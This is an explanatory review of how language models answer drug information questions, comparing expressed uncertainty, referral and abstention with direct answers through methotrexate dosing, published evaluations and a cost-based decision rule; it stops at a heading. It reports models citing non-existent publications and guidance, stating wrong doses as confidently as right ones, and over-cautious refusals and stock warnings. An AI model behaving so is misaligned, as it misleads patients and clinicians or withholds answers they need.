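# Language models in clinical drug information: expert review, expressed uncertainty and humility

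## Drug questions, language models and the errors they make

Drug information questions are about a medicine's dose, side effects, interactions with other medicines, contraindications (the conditions in which a patient should not take it) or use in a particular patient. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and patients ask them every day. Many now turn to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, which produce a fluent answer within seconds. Patients are drawn to these models, according to Aydin, Karabacak and colleagues (2025) in *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models*, because they can ask about doses, interactions and alternatives in plain language without waiting to see anyone. Some of the answers are wrong. An answer is high-risk if acting on it could cause serious harm when it is wrong or incomplete, and answers about doses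 and interactions are often high-risk.

People who work on the problem disagree about how to address it. Some want the model to express uncertainty and refer the reader to a professional. Others want it to answer directly and completely, because warnings can make the information the reader wants harder to find. A third group puts little trust in anything a model adds to its own answer and relies on expert review, in which pharmacists or doctors check the training data, the test answers or the answers in use. Which approach is right depends a good deal on what sort of errors models make and whether readers can tell from the wording that an answer is wrong.

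### What a drug information service does

Many hospitals and some pharmacy schools run a drug information service (outside the US, often "medicines information"), where pharmacists answer questions that colleagues could not settle at the bedside or the pharmacy counter. Yorkston, Borrie and Chin (2026), in *A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries*, describe this work as interpretation and clinical judgement of complex scenarios. According to their conference abstract, the questions they sampled from the service in Christchurch, New Zealand, concerned pregnancy and breastfeeding, pharmaceutical matters, dosage and administration, and interactions and adverse reactions. Before answering, the pharmacist usually has to find out details about the patient, such as age, kidney function, other medicines and the condition being treated.

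The pharmacist then consults the label and curated monographs. The label is the official, regulator-approved document on a medicine, called the prescribing information in the United States and the summary of product characteristics in Europe. Curated monographs are entries on single drugs that editors compile from labels, trials and guidelines and keep up to date. The American database Micromedex and the *British National Formulary* are two collections of them. If neither the label nor a monograph answers the question, the pharmacist goes to the research literature.

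Methotrexate shows what these references contain and why reading them correctly matters. Doctors prescribe it in low doses for rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and other inflammatory diseases, and on other schedules for some cancers. The US label for the tablets, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (revised May 2026), gives the starting dose for adults with rheumatoid arthritis as 7.5 mg once a week, or three 2.5 mg tablets. Above 20 mg a week, the risk of serious reactions rises, including myelosuppression, in which the bone marrow makes too few blood cells. The boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, lists deaths among patients who took the tablets once a day by mistake.

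Few medicines are taken weekly, and even methotrexate isn't always. One lymphoma regimen on the same label uses 2.5 mg two to four times a week. According to EMA's *New measures to avoid potentially fatal dosing errors with methotrexate* (2019), a notice from the European Union's medicines regulator, some cancer regimens involve daily doses, and the mistake can arise at any step from prescribing the tablets to taking them. The advice on folic acid also depends on the diagnosis. Arthritis patients should take it because it reduces side effects, but cancer patients should avoid it unless their clinician directs otherwise, because it may weaken the treatment.

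People were making this mistake long before chatbots. *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis*, a case report, cites a study of four Danish registers that found 173 methotrexate errors of various kinds, nine of them fatal. *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* describes a patient who took 15 mg, an ordinary weekly dose, five days in a row and developed mouth and skin sores. *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate* (Brühwiler, Gresch and Schwappach, 2023) reports a survey of Swiss pharmacists in which 35% of those in community pharmacies and 48% of those in hospitals had come across such an error by a physician, pharmacist or nurse. In 65 of 68 community pharmacies and 24 of 34 hospital pharmacies, the software raised no alert when someone entered a daily dose, so a person would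 have had to catch the error if a chatbot's wrong "daily" had reached a prescription there.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model does not have a drug's label to consult unless someone supplies it. It learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. It stores what it learns as numerical weights, which it uses to generate an answer one likely token at a time. The training text may well include the methotrexate label alongside cancer protocols, forum posts and case reports of daily overdoses, but next-token prediction does not mark the label as the authoritative source. In its summary of a 2026 study of chatbots and medical misinformation, the drug reference company epocrates reports the researchers' view that models can state false claims as authoritatively as true ones, possibly because they predict words without weighing evidence.

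Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on examples of the answers they want. For example, pharmacists might write a thousand good answers to dosing questions, and training on these would make the model more likely to answer that way. In preference tuning, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is one form, developers train the model on judgments of which of two answers is better. If the judges keep choosing the methotrexate answer that warns against daily use, the model becomes more likely to give such warnings. It becomes less likely to give them if the judges keep choosing a shorter answer without one.

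Instead of answering from training alone, a model can use retrieval-augmented generation. A search finds documents that seem relevant to the question, the system gives the model passages from them, and the model writes its answer from those passages, usually with citations. OpenEvidence, a US service for clinicians, uses this method with curated medical sources. Its maker reports that over 40% of US physicians, about 400,000 people, consult it daily, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations.

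Retrieval makes an answer easier to check, but the answer's quality depends on what the search finds. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a test on drug information queries in Thailand, Copilot cited sources ranging from Britain's National Health Service and a university pharmacy faculty to Pantip, a popular web forum, while ChatGPT and Gemini cited nothing. Even with a good source, the model can summarise it wrongly or apply it to a patient the research did not cover.

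### Where the doubt comes from

An answer about a medicine can be doubtful because the evidence is thin, because facts about the patient are missing, or because the model lacks information that a reference would have supplied. All three problems occur with methotrexate.

According to the label, the safety of the tablets in patients with liver disease "is unknown". Even a pharmacist with every reference at hand could not give a more definite answer. An honest answer includes this gap in the evidence, and the decision then depends on judgement about the particular patient.

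Missing facts about the patient are a different problem, because somebody knows them. Whether 7.5 mg a week is a sensible starting dose depends on kidney function, blood counts, alcohol, other medicines and whether the patient is pregnant (for arthritis, pregnancy rules the drug out). A chatbot has none of this information unless the user types it in, and a patient may not know that it matters. Aydin and colleagues regard the lack of individual patient data as a fundamental barrier to personal advice. They cite a study in which ChatGPT got only 16.7% of dose adjustments right for patients with impaired kidneys when the answer had to take account of kidney markers and other illnesses. Developers are trying to supply this data through hospitals. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reported in December that the company was offering to connect its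 tool to hospitals' electronic health records for free. That may help a doctor on a ward, but it doesn't help a patient taking the drug at home.

The weekly schedule is on the label, no expert disputes it, and it holds for every patient who takes the drug for rheumatoid arthritis, so it belongs to neither kind. If a model answers "daily", the error comes from the model. Comparing models with a reference is one way to measure how common such errors are. In a study that Aydin and colleagues describe, on the safety of non-prescription medicines and supplements for people with kidney disease, ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with Micromedex 64.5% of the time and ChatGPT-4 81.4%. Both models often classed supplements as having "unknown toxicity". Readers cannot tell from that phrase whether researchers have not established the toxicity or only the model lacks the answer.

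The distinction matters because each problem needs a different response. If the evidence is thin, the model should say so. If the user has left out necessary facts, it should ask for them. If the model itself lacks the knowledge, it should look up the answer or refer the user to somebody who knows. "Please consult your doctor" fits all three cases equally well, so the reader can't tell which one applies.

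### One question, three answers

If a patient asks how much methotrexate to take for rheumatoid arthritis, a confident wrong answer might be, "The usual starting dose is 7.5 mg once a day, with food. Your doctor may raise it after a few weeks." The answer reads like a leaflet and the number is right, but the dose should be taken once a week, not once a day. Taken daily, it adds up to 52.5 mg a week, more than two and a half times the level above which, according to the label, the risk of serious reactions increases.

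A vague answer might read: "Methotrexate doses vary from person to person, and the drug can have serious side effects. Always follow the advice of your doctor or pharmacist." This is all true, but it leaves out that methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis is taken once a week, not daily. A patient who has misread the packet would go on taking it every day, which can be fatal.

A better answer would be: "For rheumatoid arthritis, adults usually start at 7.5 mg once a week, always on the same day. Do not take it every day; people have died from that mistake. Your dose depends on your kidneys, liver, blood counts and other medicines, which you haven't told me about, and you must not take it for arthritis if you are pregnant. Check the dose and the day with your pharmacist before the first tablet. If you have already taken it on several days this week, get medical help now."

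This last answer contains *expressed uncertainty*, a statement in words or numbers of how likely the answer is to be wrong and why. Here, the missing facts it lists are the reason it might be wrong. When a model gives its confidence as a number, one can also check its *calibration*, for example whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

A *disclaimer* is a general statement that the model is not a professional or may be mistaken, such as "I am an AI and this is not medical advice." The same disclaimer could be added to all three answers, including the lethal one. A *referral* is advice to consult a pharmacist, a doctor or an emergency service. The vague answer and the better one both contain a referral, but the better one also has the patient check the dose and the day, and separates the routine check from the emergency.

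*Abstention* means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or the facts to answer safely. A model asked for the exact dose for a patient with failing kidneys, but given no test results, should decline and name the results it needs. *Deferral* means passing the question to a human expert, who then decides. For example, a hospital system could pass any methotrexate question involving a kidney problem to the pharmacist on duty. A referral instead leaves it to the reader to contact the expert, which the reader may not do.

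*Humility* is broader than any of these. It means recognising the limits of one's knowledge, acting on them and saying so. One can judge a model's humility only from its behaviour. The better answer above is humble in this sense, though mostly firm. It gives the weekly schedule without hedging, because the schedule is not in doubt, and holds back where the answer depends on facts about the patient.

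*Over-caution* is the opposite error to a confident wrong answer. An over-cautious model warns, refers or refuses when a direct answer would have been safe and useful. For example, if a patient asks only whether methotrexate for arthritis is taken daily or weekly, the answer is "weekly". If the model instead says it cannot give medical advice, the patient may guess.

### The error record

The best-known early test came from Long Island University in New York, whose College of Pharmacy runs a drug information service. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists announced the results in *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (PR Newswire, 2023). Sara Grossman and colleagues took 45 questions the service had received over 16 months in 2022 and 2023. Pharmacists answered each one, and a second investigator reviewed the answer. The team dropped six questions because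 there was too little published research for a data-based answer, and asked the free version of ChatGPT the other 39.

Ten of ChatGPT's 39 answers were satisfactory. Of the rest, 11 did not directly address the question, 10 were inaccurate and 12 were incomplete, with some overlap. Solomon (2023), in *ChatGPT Shows Poor Performance in Answering Drug-Related Questions*, reports that ChatGPT did well on a third of the complex questions and 23% of the simpler ones. The sample is too small for that gap to mean much, but nothing here suggests that ChatGPT could be relied on for simpler questions. The researchers asked for references every time. ChatGPT supplied them for eight answers, and in all eight cases they included publications that do not exist.

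In two of the errors, ChatGPT failed to express doubt, for different reasons. Asked about taking Paxlovid, the COVID-19 antiviral, with the blood-pressure drug verapamil, it replied that there were no reported interactions. Pharmacists know of one that can lower a patient's blood pressure too far, so the model lacked an established fact. The other question was how to convert a spinal dose of baclofen, a drug for muscle spasm, into an oral one. KSL's *ChatGPT struggles to answer medical questions, new research finds* reports that Grossman's team could find no scientifically established conversion. ChatGPT gave one anyway, credited it to two medical organisations that have issued no such guidance, and then mixed up its units in a worked example, making the oral dose a thousand times too low. A patient on that dose could go into withdrawal, with hallucinations and seizures. Grossman remarked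 that the answers looked professional, which could easily sway a reader unable to judge them. The six questions dropped from the study were those for which "nobody knows" would have been close to the right answer, so the study provides little evidence of how often the model would have said so.

These findings are dated, since free ChatGPT in 2023 ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which tested ChatGPT 3.5 between May and September 2023 on real German-language queries about drug treatment, likewise found that physicians outperformed it. Other early results were less bleak. *Evaluation of inpatient medication guidance from an artificial intelligence chatbot* compared a chatbot and a conventional drug database with pharmacists on 200 hospital questions. The chatbot answered only 160 of them. Graders accepted 85% of those answers as clinically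 correct, about the same share as for the database, but only 65% as complete and 71% as safe. A correct answer can evidently still be unsafe because of what it omits, as the vague methotrexate answer is.

*Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld, 2024) tested Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Copilot, on patients' questions about 50 common drugs. Its answers had a mean accuracy of 88.7% and a mean completeness of 76.7%. Experts also rated a subset of 20 answers. According to the BMJ Group, they judged that 22% could lead to death or severe harm and 42% to mild or moderate harm, regardless of how likely that harm was.

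The Christchurch study appeared in August 2026, but it also tested old systems. Yorkston and colleagues entered 20 questions that their service had answered in November 2023 into Copilot and Gemini in January 2024 and again in May 2024, beginning each time with "I'm a pharmacist". Two medicines information pharmacists and a clinical pharmacologist compared the first-round answers with the service's own and agreed on scores. Only 6 of the 40 answers, four from Copilot and two from Gemini, were correct, carried no risk of harm and had enough information to begin managing the patient. Another 28 were incomplete. The second round showed no significant change, though with 20 questions the study could have detected only a large one.

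The Christchurch reviewers rated none of the 40 answers as carrying a high risk of harm. A difference in how the two groups rated harm helps explain the contrast with the Bing study's 22%. The Bing raters considered how bad the outcome could be, regardless of how likely it was. The Christchurch reviewers rated the risk of harm from answers to a self-identified pharmacist, who would presumably notice a gap. Twelve of the answers also led the reviewers to re-examine their own service's replies, and the authors think this may have improved some of those replies. Nearly all of these studies use the experts' answer as the standard, although it can be wrong.

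Newer tools that retrieve documents make a different kind of error. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated, in contrast to the eight sets of invented references in 2023. They did not test whether the cited papers support OpenEvidence's claims about them.

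A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reviewed the literature on OpenEvidence and ran drug therapy queries of its own choosing, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a medical librarians' notice. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence gave a dangerously high dose for a heart medicine and answered a question about managing a miscarriage with a summary of research that did not apply. Because the team picked its queries to probe for weaknesses, the study does not provide an error rate. It does show that a wrong answer can come with a correct citation to a real paper. A busy doctor may find this harder to catch than an invented reference, because it requires reading the paper rather than just searching for it.

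The error rate of such tools depends heavily on the question. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes a test by Surbaugh and Moeller of dosing advice for long-acting antipsychotic injections. OpenEvidence was right 95% of the time, with one wrong answer, which implies about twenty queries. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time. Most errors across the four tools tested involved missed doses. The most recent figures come from Doximity, which has a commercial interest in the result. In *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, Hughes (2026) reported in October that the company had found its own dose verification tool more accurate than general-purpose models.

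A 2026 study by Ipema and colleagues, also described in Pharmacy Times, comes closest to a direct comparison of OpenEvidence with pharmacists. They gave OpenEvidence, ChatGPT and three other clinical chatbots (Clair, Glass and DougallGPT) 30 questions that drug information pharmacists had already answered. Three pharmacists independently graded the answers on a 25-point scale called CLEAR. OpenEvidence averaged 17.82 and ChatGPT 15.72, and every chatbot scored significantly below the pharmacists. Pharmacy Times identifies the systems only by product name, so the scores can't be tied to particular model versions, and the graders may well have preferred the way other pharmacists write. CLEAR covers completeness, freedom from false information, supporting evidence, appropriateness and relevance. The Christchurch reviewers scored content, patient management and risk of harm. Neither scheme scores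 expressions of doubt separately, so a wrong answer that included a warning that it might be wrong might score no better than a wrong answer stated with confidence.

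## The case for stating doubt and referring to a professional

People who want models to state doubt and refer users to a professional argue that a wrong dose is less likely to hurt anyone if the answer also includes what might make it wrong and who can check it. Leo Anthony Celi, a physician and MIT researcher, says in MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* that people now use AI "as an oracle" and could use it "as a coach". In *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer*, the psychiatrist Lesaca (2026) wants AI to learn, as doctors in training do, to answer if it can, ask for any facts it needs, and hold back if a reply could put the patient at risk. Lesaca counts restraint as part of good care because deciding not to prescribe or not to reassure is often among the most important decisions a physician makes.

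A language model writes "once a day" as smoothly as "once a week", so a patient cannot tell from the wording which to doubt. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) calls this "compulsory confidence". It draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a claim counts as scientific because it is open to refutation. If a system sounds confident whatever the input, its users cannot tell from outside when a question is beyond its competence.

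Patients can rarely catch a model's mistakes, because somebody who could spot a wrong methotrexate schedule would seldom need to ask about it. Doctors and pharmacists are better placed to catch them, but Lange, who worked with Celi on BODHI, a design framework for humble medical AI, says that disagreeing with a fluent, reasonable-sounding system takes considerable mental effort, "especially in a busy shift" (quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Lange concludes that the system should show its uncertainty so that clinicians don't have to second-guess it constantly.

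The professional also has facts that the model lacks. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a test of ChatGPT at a drug information centre in Hannover, 68 of 70 queries concerned a particular patient, and 30% involved a dose or its adjustment. Nearly all came from physicians at a university hospital, and patients' own questions may well be more general. According to *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology*, the model may give a general answer that misses an exception important for safety when a clinical question leaves out details. A pharmacist would ask for the missing details or look them up in the patient's record.

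### When to answer and when to refer

A model need not refer every question to a professional. How sure it should be before answering depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a referral earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average, which is better than a referral only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

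If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, *c* is 1 and the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 19, the threshold is 95%, because at that accuracy twenty answers would on average include nineteen right ones, which gain 19 points, and one wrong one, which loses 19.

Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right about each of two questions. The first is whether a packet of ordinary tablets can stay in a bathroom cabinet. A mistake might waste the packet, so let the penalty *c* be 1. The second is about a methotrexate dose. Let *c* be 19 there, which is if anything low for an error that can kill. Answering is worth an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points for the storage question and 0.8 − 3.8 = −3 points for the methotrexate question. The model should therefore answer the first and refer the second.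 No single confidence threshold can make it do that, because the model is equally likely to be right about both and would either answer both or refer both.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same rule for testing language models. They start from the threshold *t* and set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. Most existing tests in effect set the penalty at zero, so a model does best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues would state the threshold in each question. They agree that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An arbitrary threshold is good enough for a fair test, but for a service that answers questions about medicines, somebody has to decide how much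 harm to attribute to a wrong dose. *Before the Clinic* (2025), on design principles for healthcare AI, proposes that developers check how a system behaves at different thresholds and then choose one with clinicians.

### Chow's reject option

The rule is older than language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A worn character can resemble more than one numeral, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. The collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints Chow's 1957 paper and a 1970 paper in which Chow worked out how errors trade off against rejections.

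Chow proved that the best rule is to reject whenever the most likely reading has a probability below 1 − *t*, where *t* is the number of points lost by rejecting instead of reading correctly, divided by the number lost by making an error instead of reading correctly. In the scoring used above, a correct reading earns 1 point, a rejection earns 0 and an error loses *c*, so *t* is 1/(1 + *c*). The machine should therefore accept a reading whose probability is above *c*/(1 + *c*), the same threshold as before.

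The 1970 paper also shows that rejecting uncertain readings removes correct ones along with errors, and that more correct readings are lost for each error prevented as the confidence threshold rises. At a threshold of 95%, a model refers twenty borderline questions to prevent one error, although it would have answered the other nineteen correctly. That may be justified for methotrexate, but it plainly isn't for common household medicines.

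This simple threshold holds only if all errors are equally serious. Chow recognized in 1957 that they aren't, noting that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. The general version of the rule gives each kind of error its own penalty. Suppose a model is 96% likely to be right about a methotrexate dose. If the remaining 4% consists of slightly high weekly doses, with a penalty of 5 points each, answering is worth 0.76 points on average and the model should answer. If the 4% consists of "daily" in place of "weekly", with a penalty of 100 points each, answering is worth about −3 points and the model should refer the question to a professional. The overall chance of being right is the same in both cases, so that number alone is not enough to decide whether to answer or refer.

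### Humility in the wording

A threshold determines whether a model answers but not how it words the answer, and some supporters of this view think the wording matters just as much. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that a model can have accurate probabilities and still mislead its readers. In one example, a model assigns 70% confidence to each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, so its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", readers who trust the replies will be wrong 30% of the time without any warning. DeVilling compares this to a doctor who is 60% confident of a diagnosis but tells the patient, "You definitely have X". The doctor has misled the patient even if such diagnoses are right exactly 60% of the time.

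DeVilling's criticism of calibration concerns confidence scores inside the system, which the reader never sees. Tests of older models show how far these scores can differ from the confidence a model states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that period on exam questions. When prompted for their confidence, the models gave figures above 80% whether their answers were right or wrong. The probabilities they computed for their answers were a better guide, because they exceeded 80% more often for correct answers than for wrong ones.

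DeVilling proposes matching the wording to the model's confidence. Above 90%, the model would state the answer plainly. Between 60% and 80%, it would add a qualifier, and below 60% it would begin with its doubt. These bands ignore how harmful a mistake would be, so they would have to change with the stakes, as the threshold does. For example, a model with 92% confidence in a methotrexate dose would state it plainly, although it should refer the question to a professional when *c* is 19.

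DeVilling also suggests a ratio of how confident an answer sounds to how well the evidence supports it. A ratio far above 1 means the answer is overconfident, and one far below 1 means it is too hesitant. An answer that hedges about whether methotrexate for arthritis is taken weekly would therefore also fail, since that schedule is not in doubt. DeVilling concedes that the problem of measuring the support for an answer is still unsolved, and the paper offers an argument without new experiments.

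Philosophers agree less about what intellectual humility is than DeVilling suggests. DeVilling credits Linda Zagzebski with the view that it includes being suitably modest in expressing one's beliefs, and takes from Robert Roberts and Jay Wood the idea that a humble person doesn't assert more than they are in a position to know. *Too humble for words* instead interprets Roberts and Wood as meaning an unusually low concern for one's status compared with others, which is hard to apply to software. It also describes several rival accounts. Some philosophers think humility consists in fitting one's attitude towards one's own beliefs to the evidence, in which case good calibration would be most of what humility requires. Whitcomb and colleagues think it consists in "owning" one's limitations by being mindful of them and accepting them. Priest connects it with respect for other people as thinkers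 and concern for how well they think. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* likewise found no agreed definition in philosophy or psychology.

Priest's account probably suits DeVilling's argument best, since anyone who wants a listener to judge well will tell them which parts of an answer are uncertain. But the practical point doesn't depend on any of these definitions. Patients decide how far to trust an answer from its wording, so if everything is stated with equal confidence, they will trust the guesses as much as the facts.

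### Specific doubt and stock warnings

Putting a disclaimer on every answer would be an easy way to meet the demand for humble wording, but it wouldn't show readers which answers are wrong. Stating doubt is useful when the answer specifies what is unknown and how to find out. "Consult a healthcare professional before taking any medicine" does neither. A reader could act the same day on a more specific warning, such as "This dose may be too high if your kidneys are weak. Your last blood test should include a figure called eGFR. Give it to the pharmacist before you take the first tablet."

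One way to tell a useful statement of doubt from a stock one is to ask whether it could go unchanged into an answer about another drug. *Exploring Applications of Transfer-State Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, uses a similar test. Its coders counted a response as humble only if the statement of limits was connected to the content of the question, and gave no credit for formulas such as "As an AI...". According to MIT News, a system built on the BODHI design should also flag when its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, then either request the specific tests or history that would settle the question or recommend a specialist. The developers are starting to build the design into hospital systems, and MIT News reports no results for patients so far.

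What the model should show also depends on why it is uncertain. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), on AI systems that prescribe autonomously, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, where the model has seen too few similar cases, from aleatoric uncertainty, where the case itself is ambiguous. For an ambiguous case, it proposes giving the clinician a summary of the competing options. For epistemic uncertainty, it proposes showing no recommendation, because clinicians tend to accept a suggestion even when it is wrong. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about what clinicians will want. The hypothesis is plausible, and it goes against the common practice of giving a best guess with a caveat.

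Stating doubt can be overdone, even when the doubt is specific. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (2025), a paper on systems for dementia care, recommends showing clinicians which feature of a case makes the system uncertain, but cautions that uncertainty flags can cause alarm fatigue and undue doubt, and can worry patients and families.

### A probability the model may not have

The calculation depends on *p*, the model's chance of being right, and the model's estimate of *p* may be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule to train and score models on factual questions, and notes that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that its estimate is accurate. When the stakes are high, small errors in the estimate do a lot of damage. Suppose a model estimates that it has a 96% chance of being right about a methotrexate dose when the true chance is 90%. It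 answers because its estimate is above the 95% threshold, and each such answer loses a point on average.

The requirement is a little weaker than it looks, because Chow's rule needs only the side of the threshold on which the probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a threshold of 95%, a model that can't tell 97% from 99.9% would still make the right choice. Developers can also correct for known errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and that separate thresholds for different classes of data do better. A developer who finds a model overconfident about doses but not about storage could raise the threshold for doses alone. Finding this out requires comparing the model's confidence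 with its accuracy on each kind of question, and there is reason to worry about the result. When *CLEAR* (2026), a test of medical models unrelated to the grading scale of that name, added "I don't know" to the possible answers, only 4 of 17 models shifted towards it in the way the researchers expected.

### What a referral costs

Treating a referral as harmless is harder to defend. Chow's rejected characters were rescanned or inspected by a person, so every one was dealt with. A patient whom a chatbot refers to a pharmacist may not be able to reach one, or may have to wait until Monday. Even doctors may have nobody to ask. According to *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, drug information centres are mostly at university hospitals, and smaller clinics often can't afford one. A referral can also leave out something the patient urgently needed to know, which is the main objection from supporters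 of direct answers.

Handing the question to a professional doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model. In *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?*, a summary of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Celi and two colleagues, Monnerat asks hospitals to decide in advance who reviews the questions a model passes on and how quickly.

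The rule can take these drawbacks into account. If a referral loses *r* points, the threshold falls to (*c* − *r*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 19 and *r* at 5, the model should answer when its confidence is above 70%, instead of 95%. If the patient can easily phone a good pharmacist, the referral may be worth half a point, which raises the threshold to 97.5%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version for classification in which the penalty for rejecting varies from case to case, and drug questions seem to need something similar. A chatbot usually lacks information about whether the patient has anyone to ask, but it could find out with one question.

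A threshold of 70% for methotrexate is still alarming, but a model can give part of an answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response that meets the required confidence. A model's confidence might be 80% for the right dose for a particular patient with arthritis and more than 99% for the fact that the drug is taken weekly. It can then leave the dose to the prescriber, explain why, and state firmly that the patient must not take the tablets every day, so that a patient who can't reach a pharmacist until Monday knows not to take another dose tomorrow.

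## The case for direct answers with few warnings

The most useful sentence in that partial answer is the instruction not to take methotrexate every day. Supporters of direct answers want models to write more sentences like it. They think a model should give the dose, the schedule and the exceptions that matter for the question, leave out warnings that would apply to any drug, and seldom refuse. They want to prevent harm as much as the supporters of caution do, but they also count the harm done when someone needs an answer and doesn't get one.

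### Warnings on every answer

A warning is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about medicines and gets 50 wrong. If every answer ends with "consult your doctor", a reader who sees the warning still knows only that the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong.

Now suppose the model warns on 40 of the 50 wrong answers and on 95 of the 950 right ones. Of the 135 answers with a warning, about 30% are wrong. Of the 865 without one, about 1% are wrong. The reader has a reason to check the first group and can reasonably act on the second. If the developer then asks for more caution, and the model still warns on 40 wrong answers but now on 460 right ones, only 8% of the answers with a warning are wrong, which makes the warnings less useful.

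Supporters of caution would mostly accept this, since they also object to stock warnings. The main disagreement is over whether a model can identify its own wrong answers. If it can, a few well-placed warnings are worth having. Otherwise, extra warnings are attached to right and wrong answers alike, and mainly make the right ones harder to use.

### NOHARM and the harm done by omissions

The best evidence that incomplete answers are dangerous comes from NOHARM, a test of medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built it from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for written advice about a patient. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists also approved ten variants of each case, 1,000 in all, whose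 changes should not affect the advice.

For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug at a stated dose or sending the patient to the emergency department. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each of the 4,249 actions on a nine-point scale without seeing one another's ratings, giving 12,747 ratings. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a harmful omission. A rating of 3 or less means recommending the action is itself harmful. Ratings at either end of the scale indicate severe potential harm, but the team counted harm as severe only when all three raters agreed.

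The July 2026 version of the paper covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve documents. Other language models graded the answers against the physicians' ratings. On a sample that physicians also graded, these models agreed with the physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another. The best system made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, and the rest were harmful recommendations.

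Wu and colleagues also scored a control that recommended doing nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system they tested. Supporters of direct answers see this as the relevant comparison, because a refusal gives the doctor no more advice than the control does. A doctor can look elsewhere after a refusal, so refusing would probably do less harm than the 37% figure suggests. But the figure makes it hard to treat a refusal as harmless, as the simplest version of Chow's rule does.

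The paper's first version, from December 2025, tested 31 older models and measured their *restraint*, which is high when a model recommends few actions of doubtful value. OpenAI's o3-mini had the most restraint of any model but was also the least complete, recommending every highly appropriate action in only 28.2% of cases. Across 176 single models and combinations of models, safety was highest at intermediate restraint and lower for those that recommended very little or nearly everything.

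Doctors seem to benefit from the fuller advice. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 physicians each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans. In the transcripts, the model also made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out. If the physicians had adopted all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's answers.

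Some of the omissions are less alarming than the label suggests. The grading was strict, and an action that was implied but not stated often counted as missing. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting. Wu and colleagues say the rates describe this set of cases under this scoring and aren't rates of harm to real patients. The cases are also doctors' questions about managing a patient, and medication is only one part of that.

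NOHARM supports complete answers more clearly than it supports dropping referrals. In one example, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, and her doctor asks whether she can continue. A weaker answer, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommends going ahead with the next infusion, but more slowly and with drugs to dampen a reaction. A stronger answer, from GPT-5.5, recommends holding the next dose, speaking to the treating oncologist, referring her urgently to an allergy specialist and telling her which symptoms mean she should go to the emergency department. The grader found no errors in it. This answer is direct, and it consists mostly of referrals and warnings, each with a stated purpose. Cutting them for brevity would be the kind of omission that NOHARM penalises.

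### Refusals of legitimate questions

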